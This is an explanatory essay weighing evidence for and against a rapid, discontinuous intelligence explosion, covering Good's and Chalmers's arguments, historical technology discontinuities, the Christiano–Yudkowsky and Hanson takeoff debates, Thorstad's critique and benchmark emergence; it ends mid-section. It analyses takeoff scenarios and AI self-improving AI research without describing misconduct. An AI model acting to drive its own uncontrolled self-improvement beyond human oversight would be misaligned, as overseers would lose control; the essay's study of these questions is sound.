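# What kinds of evidence support or undermine arguments for rapid, discontinuous AI progress

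## What does the claim of an intelligence explosion say, and what counts as evidence for it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster and become far more capable than humans. Many writers call it the singularity. The idea dates from the early 1960s, and for decades people discussed it mainly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. Economists now model it, and AI companies publish figures on how much their own systems contribute to AI research. People still disagree widely about whether it will happen, partly because they use the same phrase for several claims, some much bolder than others, and often treat evidence for a modest claim as evidence for a bold one.

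### The argument from Good to Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

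An earlier version of the argument, in Good (1962), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, goes into more detail about engineering. Good thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the level of a human baby would cost many times more, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a better design. By "explosive" Good meant far faster than anything that had happened in any science, but not infinitely fast. He guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. He also allowed that machines might hit a ceiling and end up merely "fantastically useful" for jobs like information retrieval, though he thought this was unlikely.

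Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name, the singularity, and a new timetable. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) inferred from decades of steady improvement in computer hardware that greater-than-human intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030. That intelligence would then drive progress and create still more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge compared this to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would open a similar gap over humans. If he was wrong, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex design work behind it.

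The philosopher David Chalmers turned all this into premises that a critic could reject one at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. AI will exist before long.
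2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step is also qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to make other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or money, or a decision not to continue. These terms are loose enough that Chalmers's conclusion would be true even if AI++ took thirty years to follow AI+, though many people would hesitate to call that an explosion.

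For the first premise Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution has already produced human-level intelligence without any foresight. The second rests on the thought that whatever method produces AI will probably be one that people can improve. (Biological reproduction is an exception. Better sex, Chalmers remarked, doesn't make the babies geniuses.)

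The explosion depends on the third premise, which in turn needs what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, a 10% gain in intelligence might yield a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would design a better one, but the whole infinite series would end up only about 21% above where it began. Chalmers thought diminishing returns of this kind were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument's own structure. He still leaned towards accepting the thesis, because small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. Turing, for example, helped give the world the computer, unlike the average person.

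In a later reply to a symposium of 26 articles on the paper, Chalmers wrote that the argument may depend largely on this thesis and regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, superteachers would produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects a teaching explosion, yet the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't establish the conclusion, and any reason to think AI is different has to come from facts about AI.

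### What it means to design a better machine

Developers train a modern AI model instead of writing its abilities by hand. They start with a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers and feed it a huge body of examples, mostly text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the program's predictions slightly better. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. "Compute" is the field's word for the computing power used to train models, run finished ones and test research ideas.

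Models get better in two ways, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a study by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. Developers can use more compute, by buying more or better chips. For example, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could write working computer code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Developers can also improve the software, which includes the model's structure, the training method, the data and the tools around the finished system.

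Algorithmic efficiency measures the second way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so efficiency doubles when a new method reaches the same level with half the compute. By one simple measure, the compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year.

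Gains in compute and efficiency roughly multiply. A developer with twice the compute and three times the efficiency can train a model that would once have needed six times the compute. The relationship is approximate because some improved methods show their full benefit only in very large training runs.

Most current debate concerns the software half, because new chips need factories and power stations, whereas a company can use a better training method on the chips it already owns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines a software-driven explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with fixed compute and human labour. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that a model of rising efficiency describes an explosion of labour, since the same chips run ever more copies of an equally able worker. Good's argument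 was instead about the worker becoming more intelligent.

### Five claims that share a name

The vocabulary is a mess. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, observe that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI research with no humans in it. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom wrote that METR note, therefore avoid it as a technical term and define four others:

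| Term | Meaning in Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Today's outputs return as tomorrow's inputs, as happens with most technologies |
| R&D automatability | AI can make technical improvements on its own, at least as well as human researchers and at equal cost |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to speed up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute |
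| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time |

None of the four guarantees the next. Good goes straight from the second row to the fourth with the word "unquestionably". Cunningham and colleagues object that even fully automating research might not cause an explosion if ideas get harder to find or some scarce input becomes a bottleneck.

Ordinary arguments about the pace of AI mix five claims, each of which can be true while the next is false: that progress is fast, that it is accelerating, that it jumps, that it sustains its own acceleration, and that it goes to infinity in finite time.

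If efficiency improves 2.5-fold every year, progress is very fast but steady, because the doubling time stays at about nine months. People often call such growth accelerating because the line on an ordinary chart bends upwards. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, the amount a quantity gains each year, from relative growth, the percentage it gains. Under exponential growth, absolute growth rises while relative growth stays constant. Relative growth is the relevant measure in the debate about explosions, so progress accelerates only if the doubling time shrinks, say from nine months to eight and then to seven.

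AI progress can accelerate without any sudden jump. Forethought's case for a software explosion explicitly assumes only ordinary improvements that help produce further improvements, with no discontinuity. A smooth historical record is therefore a good argument against predictions of sudden leaps, but it does little to undermine Forethought's case.

Progress can also be discontinuous without being self-sustaining, as it would be if a single discovery delivered ten years of progress in a month and the old pace then resumed. Acceleration driven from outside is more likely to be mistaken for a self-sustaining process. If companies add research staff and chips at an ever faster rate, progress may well speed up, but the speed-up will end when the spending levels off.

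A numerical example shows the difference between the last two claims. If capability doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on, it will have doubled 1,023 times after ten years, which multiplies its starting value by a 308-digit number. Growth keeps accelerating, but capability is finite at every date. If instead the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Chalmers quotes an old calculation of this kind by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which AI designers double their own speed after two years, then after one more year, then after another six months, and reach the limit within four years. Ord shows that researchers often conflate the two patterns in their models, because the equation most of them use makes all faster-than-exponential growth reach infinity in a finite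 time.

The claim under debate is close to the definition in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper contrasts this with the "rapid but largely steady progress" of the last few years, so even people who take an explosion seriously can agree that one had not started by then. Hardly anyone expects infinite growth, and Ord isn't sure that a single person in the field does. Researchers take the point where a model reaches infinity as the place where it must stop describing the world. For example, a 1960 model fitted the growth of world population so well that its curve could be extended to an infinite population in 2026. In October, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) noted that the date was a month away and the population still finite, and the date has now passed.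 A critic who shows that infinite growth is impossible has therefore refuted a claim that few people defend.

### The chain the argument needs

For an explosion in this sense, four things have to be true, each resting on the ones before.

**AI can do AI research.** This means generating ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging what to try next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that AI can also improve its successors by producing better training data or by dividing labour among many AI systems. Benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and successes at specialised tasks such as mathematics or programming are relevant to this link. Both show ability under test conditions, but a research project includes much that no test covers.

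**The argument assumes that greater AI ability speeds up progress as a whole.** The speedup may be smaller than expected if some of the work stays slow. If AI does half the work of a project instantly and the other half takes as long as before, the project finishes twice as fast, and further improvement on the automated half won't help. The bottleneck most often suggested is experiments that have to wait for scarce compute. Relevant evidence includes measurements of how much more work people at AI companies get done with AI, and trends in the overall rate of progress.

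In an intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI's research ability speeds up the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the threshold at the point where a small gain in that ability adds enough productivity to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next gain. The intelligence needed to reach this point depends on the field, so a mediocre system in a young field might cross the threshold while a brilliant one in a field that has run out of easy ideas might not. Economists use data on research effort and its results to estimate whether AI is past the threshold, and their estimates put it close, with an explosion occurring in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. A few generations of good results wouldn't settle the question, because, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes, early gains in the ability to make improvements don't imply that the acceleration will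 last.

Part of the claim is that progress goes far before it stops. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI helps with only some parts of the work and progress surges until the other parts hold it back. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. The main evidence on how long such surges last is the history of earlier technologies, and extrapolated trends are weaker evidence. The claim also concerns how broad the gains are. Chalmers warned that the ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, might have little connection with the abilities people care about. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will improve rapidly at work that is easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, without similar gains across the economy.

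Expert judgement is hard to use because it covers all four links at once, and a forecaster who gives a low probability seldom says which link looked weak.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than it seems. Someone who gives each of the four links a two-in-three chance, if the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 20% for the whole chain. If an impressive demonstration then made the first link certain, the total would rise only to about 30%, because the chances given to the other three links would not change.

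### Evidence as a ratio

Good was a Bayesian, so he held that a person should start with a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. Gizmodo recounts that he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, because no evidence could raise a probability of zero. The same method applies to an intelligence explosion. An observation matters according to its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if an explosion is coming divided by how probable it is if progress will stay steady.

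This example starts from a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds by an observation's likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Observation | Probability if an explosion is coming | Probability if progress stays steady | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rise again this year | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
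| Benchmark scores stall | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Progress speeds up with constant staff and compute | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 60% |
| No such speed-up appears | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 10% |

Rising scores are dramatic but provide almost no evidence, because both sides expected them. A stall would be far more informative. The observation in the third row is strong evidence because it would be unlikely if progress were steady.

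Real cases are harder, partly because observations may not be independent. Two independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, would raise the probability of an explosion from 20% to 90%, but two reports of the same measurement would raise it only to 60%. There are also more than two hypotheses. Suppose a temporary spurt would produce the speed-up with probability 0.5. Someone who began with 20% on an explosion, 20% on a spurt and 60% on steady progress would now put the explosion at 43% rather than 60%, because a spurt is almost as likely to produce the speed-up.

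Early on, explosive growth looks much like steady exponential growth. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 5% less time than the last, the process reaches infinity in twenty years, yet the third doubling arrives less than two months ahead of a steady schedule. Few measurements of AI progress could detect a difference that small.

People who agree about the evidence can still hold very different beliefs if they start from different probabilities. Thorstad considers the claim so extraordinary that it should start with a low probability. An observation that raises a 20% probability to 60% would raise a 1% probability to only about 6%.

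*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the sceptics' plainest argument, that sixty years of effort and hundreds of billions of dollars have brought only smooth, predictable gains as compute and data grow, with no sign of an explosion. This record is very strong evidence against Good's own dates, 1978 and then the end of the century. It is much weaker evidence against his conditional claim that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an explosion, since nobody had built such a machine. Believers reply that the feedback takes over only past a threshold. If so, both sides should expect smooth progress up to that point, and observing it gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. The reply is fair, but a believer who makes it can't then cite the same smooth progress as a sign that the explosion is near.

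## Has technology jumped ahead of its trends before?

We can use the history of technology to estimate a starting probability that AI will leap ahead of its trends. If inventions often leap decades ahead, a forecast that AI will do so needs less support than if such leaps almost never happen. The most thorough attempt to count them is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts, which last updated it substantially in 2020. An intelligence explosion could happen without such a leap, but many people doubt that it will happen at all because they feel that technology doesn't behave like that. Counting past leaps is a way to check that feeling.

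### Converting a jump into years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress arrived. It collected record values of some metric, such as the height of the tallest building. For each new record, it estimated the trend up to that date, calculated how many years the same gain would have taken at that trend, and subtracted the years that had passed. In its example, a metric stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

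On an exponential trend, a jump's size in years of progress is the logarithm of the jump factor divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If a quantity grows 10% a year and suddenly doubles, the jump equals ln 2 / ln 1.1, or about 7.3 years of progress. AI Impacts would not count this as a discontinuity, because its threshold is ten years. If the quantity had been growing 0.5% a year, the same doubling would equal 139 years of progress, and AI Impacts would call it a "large" discontinuity because it exceeds a century.

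The measure is therefore very strict in fast-moving fields, where an advance could transform the world without counting as a jump. Algorithmic efficiency in AI improves 2.5-fold a year, so it would have to improve about 9,500-fold at once to count as a ten-year jump, and by a forty-digit factor to count as a hundred-year jump.

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship sizes to chess programs. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had a jump of at least 100 years. Because many of the records are sparse or noisy, a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke with a well-formed trend, and called those that did "robust". Twelve trends, or 32%, had a robust jump of at least 100 years. Ten events caused all of these jumps.

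Nuclear weapons are the famous case. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. Chemical explosives had doubled in power about every 500 years, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven doublings, so these rounded figures make the jump equal to about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. With fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts it at around 7,000 years, or over 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) guesses that the jump happened because nuclear reactions involve about 100,000 times as much energy per unit of mass as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between, so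 there was no bomb of intermediate power to build first.

But cost figures for the atomic bomb show no jump in explosive power per dollar, although AI Impacts considers those figures weak. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost around $10,500 in 1920. The equivalent from a 1946 atomic bomb cost about $16,800, even without a share of the Manhattan Project's development costs.

The jump in transatlantic speed in 1919 came about differently. Ships had held the record for the crossing until the first non-stop flight, which averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster and flying further ever since 1903, but a plane with a range of 1,500 miles can't cross a 1,600-mile ocean, so sixteen years of gradual improvement affected the record all at once, when the range became long enough. Grace adds that an observer of rocket speeds could have predicted a similar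 jump from intercontinental missiles in 1957. AI research may well contain thresholds of this kind, for instance if a system that needs constant human correction saves a laboratory little time and a slightly more reliable one saves a lot. Crossing such a threshold gives a one-off gain, however, so the flight is not a precedent for AI systems that go on to design better ones.

Whether a technology jumped ahead of its trend can also depend on which curve is used for the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the growth of British warships had been closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ships did not keep growing along the hyperbola. The *Great Eastern* lost money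 for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

### Which cases got in

The 32% is almost certainly too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps, and AI Impacts itself treats the result as a loose upper bound. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes gathering about ninety suggestions from questions on Facebook and Quora, a Google Images search for abrupt-looking graphs, and a public bounty. The researchers left around fifty suggestions unfinished or unexamined, often for lack of data.

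The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias. For *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each and judged whether its progress had jumped. He counted 12 "big" discontinuities, or 24%. He guessed that a third of them would hold up under closer study, so he put the chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump at roughly 10%. The sample has its own bias, since Wikipedia's editors list inventions that turned out to matter. Sempere also warned that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many. He raised the figure to 30% for AI, but admitted that he had no principled method for doing so.

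AI Impacts and Sempere both put the chance of a jump in a given technology or trend at about 0.1% per year, or 1% per decade. But AI Impacts also found that large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend. If the chance of a jump depends on how much progress a field makes rather than how many years pass, a field that makes a century's worth of progress in a decade would have far more than a 1% chance of a jump in that decade.

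Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither jumped. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the standard tool for recognising images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

A commenter on Sempere's post objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight and enough variables, anyone can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, but that progress in large ships did not look continuous to the Aztecs. This is a good reason not to assume from smooth charts that people will have time to react. The charts can still help estimate how fast the technology itself will improve.

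### Crude versions and human evolution

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that AI will probably follow the usual pattern, in which a crude version of a technology comes before the one that transforms the world. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already change the world almost as much. So growth should speed up visibly before the most powerful systems arrive. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated this argument passage by passage.

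Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. People call this view "slow takeoff", which is a little misleading because doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

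Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that new technologies have precursors, but argues that a precursor can contain nearly all of the technology and have almost none of the effect. He says there was an almost-critical nuclear pile about an hour before the first critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes too, he says, but these weren't planes that flew 80% slower. He also asks for an example of an early cryptocurrency that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

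His main evidence is human evolution. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech", as he puts it, but they are nowhere near building a spacecraft. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he argues that a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have opened up a huge range of new abilities. Brains selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans could also build nuclear power stations.

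To make such arguments more rigorous, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that each side write down a curve for the returns on cognitive investment, and state which historical observations would prove it wrong. The curve would show how much extra ability a given improvement in a mind produces. Hominid brains kept growing over evolutionary time although brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that each addition brought a larger benefit than the last, presumably because better wiring made the extra tissue more useful. He warns against using it to derive a formula for how intelligence increases with brain size.

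Christiano replies that evolution wasn't trying to make apes useful. It selected for survival and reproduction, and the ability to do science came along as a side effect. Quantities that nobody is aiming at often change abruptly, whereas companies building AI aim at usefulness directly, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. AI Impacts has data that bear on this, because its researchers sorted their metrics by how close each came to the point of the activity:

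| Kind of metric | Example | Trends | Jumps of 10+ years per trend | Jumps of 100+ years per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Basic physical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Main purpose of a product | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Christiano would expect this pattern, but the bottom row has only six trends, and the counts include jumps that weren't robust.

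Yudkowsky calls Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. He argues that different circumstances might produce a different curve, but that this is no reason to assume a smooth one. If a small change in design can produce a mind that generalises much more widely, then a designer could find that change whatever they were aiming at.

I think the evolution analogy establishes that much, at least for brains. It doesn't show whether AI developers will find such a change, or find it in one step. It also makes the human leap look more sudden than it was. People with roughly modern brains lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and most of what separates a rocket engineer from a chimpanzee is knowledge that other people accumulated. AI models already absorb much of that knowledge from human writing, so this part of the leap is not still to come for AI.

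Events have not settled the dispute. Useful but limited AI systems are now in wide commercial use, as Christiano predicted, but no four-year doubling of world output is under way. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until the world abruptly ended, so ordinary growth so far is consistent with his view.

### Changes in the growth of the world economy

The economist Robin Hanson argued against a sudden takeoff ten years before Christiano, in a late 2008 online debate about whether an AI could "foom", or improve its own abilities very quickly. He and Yudkowsky later collected the debate in a book.

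Although Hanson is a sceptic, his reading of history leaves room for much faster growth. He divides the human past into modes, each with a steady growth rate. By his rough estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and about every 1,000 years among farmers, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth sped up by a factor of about 250 with the change to farming and about 65 with the change to industry. A third change of similar size would make the world economy double every three weeks to three months.

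Robin Hanson rejects the idea that one project could go from unimpressive to overwhelming while everyone else makes no progress. In his view, useful intelligence consists of a great many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and no single insight supplies them all. Teams also buy, copy and trade one another's improvements, so a leader seldom gets far ahead of the whole field. Yudkowsky answers that economic history contains nothing like an AI rewriting itself, because people have never had access to their own source code or been able to copy themselves and run experiments on the copies.

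Two transitions are very few to base a pattern on, and nobody measured economic output in the Stone Age. But the transitions are enough to show that the world economy's growth rate can change a lot. They don't support the idea that growth will keep accelerating, because on Hanson's account it settled at a new steady rate after each one.

Grace also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 technology trends, and that in 14 of these a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new ceramic put it 140 years ahead of that trend, and it then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is confirmed, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

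Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, applied Christiano's test to estimates of past world output, looking for doublings that no slower doubling had preceded. The period from 1300 to 1600 nearly qualifies, because output doubled in those 300 years but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before them. However, output had doubled at some point in the 1,200 years up to 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

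### Thorstad's case for a heavy burden of proof

Thorstad bases his starting probability for the singularity hypothesis on how much growth it requires. In the version he criticizes, machines end up as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, which requires extremely fast growth sustained over many orders of magnitude. Few things have ever grown like that. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and hardware runs into physical limits (the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across). None of this rules out an explosion, but Thorstad concludes that its advocates need unusually strong evidence, and that the two leading philosophical defences don't provide it.

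One example, from Chalmers, is Turing's design of the computer. Thorstad points out that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Some of Turing's contemporaries were also more intelligent than he was but designed no computers, so the example is weak evidence about intelligence in general.

The other defence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which gives a simple equation:

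rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. Suppose human designers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. The system then adds its own effort, which equals theirs at first and rises with its intelligence, while recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Under these assumptions, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

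The argument depends on falling recalcitrance, which Bostrom infers from advances in software and from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Thorstad objects that the effort behind those doublings rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which suggests that gains were getting harder.

Thorstad also objects that better chips don't make machines proportionally more intelligent. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, the computing power applied grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. If intelligence works the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would need hardware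 to grow faster than exponentially.

This is Thorstad's most original argument and the one most vulnerable to a change of units. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither unit is obviously the right measure of intelligence. Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a plausible metric that grows exponentially, and they now have a candidate in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete, in human working time. They can also point out that the human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. But none of these replies gives a reason to expect the gains to continue through many orders of magnitude, and Thorstad's opponents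 still have the burden of providing one.

The size of that burden depends on the claim. Fitting five years of progress at the recent rate into one year would require algorithmic efficiency to rise about a hundredfold in that year, which is far smaller than the gap between mice and people. Thorstad himself accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

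## What can benchmark scores show about the pace of progress?

Thorstad's opponents need a measure of AI ability that can keep growing, and most of the measures they propose come from benchmarks. Benchmark scores have risen enormously, and hardly anyone doubts that models have improved. The rate of improvement is much harder to determine, because a percentage of correct answers isn't a unit of ability.

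### From behaviour to a number

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular projects, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. For each task, the model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, and writes a change to fix it. An automatic grader then runs tests on the changed program, and the score is the percentage of tasks on which the change passes.

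A model that scores 60% on a programming benchmark is very probably a better programmer than one that scores 40%, but it isn't 50% better. Suppose a mathematics benchmark contained fifty school arithmetic problems and fifty unsolved research problems. A model that learned arithmetic would jump from 0% to 50%, then stay there for years while it progressed from school mathematics to doctoral level. The same model's score would rise steadily on a test whose questions were spread evenly in difficulty.

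### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The scoring rule can also create a jump, and researchers have argued about this since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of "emergent" abilities, defined as those that larger models have and smaller models lack. For example, on a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this rise.

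Some of these cases surprised experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the cause. Google's much larger PaLM later beat chance on the task without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed. If abilities can appear this unexpectedly, a larger model might acquire a dangerous one without warning.

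A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right, the model's score is about p to the power L. (This treats errors on different tokens as independent, which isn't quite true.) For an answer of ten tokens:

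| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Suppose each question takes ten independent steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 0.50 to 0.80, it makes less than half as many errors, but its score rises by only 11 points. The smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24 points. On a test with 100 questions, a model with 0.50 accuracy per step would usually score zero, and a researcher might conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

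Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict rule but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

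Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact matching can make gradual improvement look like a jump. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an option. Schaeffer and colleagues answered this for LaMDA, another Google model, by rescoring its multiple-choice answers with partial credit for the probability it gave the right option, and the jumps disappeared. Wei and colleagues' second point is harder to answer. They found that the probability of the right answer improved smoothly even in small models, but this didn't let them predict when the ordinary score would rise sharply.

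Later work has supported both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even when scoring gave partial credit, so some jumps remain when the metric changes. However, a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes two models with equal loss and very different abilities, so loss isn't a dependable guide to what a model can do.

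*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) supports Schaeffer's view. The 19 models it tested scored near zero on a set of reasoning problems until training compute passed a certain level, after which scores rose sharply. Using only the weaker models' results, the researchers could predict how well the strongest models would do on every intermediate step. The prediction failed only on the last step of one group of problems, a simple division. Since division is unlikely to be a newly emerged ability, they suggest that small errors in the earlier steps had accumulated and made the final answers wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

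I think both sides are right about different things. If a bank needs a ten-digit account number, nine correct digits are no use, so the strict rule measures what the bank cares about. Smooth improvements in accuracy can therefore have sudden effects, much as gradual increases in the range of planes led to a sudden jump in the record for crossing the Atlantic. None of this is evidence that AI can sustain its own acceleration, since the models in these studies improved because people trained them with more compute.

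### Saturation, contamination and training for the test

Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best models get so close to full marks that further improvement no longer shows, which can look like a slowdown. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, on which models start near zero and scores climb steeply again. A chart of many benchmarks shows a series of these steep climbs, and it would look much the same if progress were steady.

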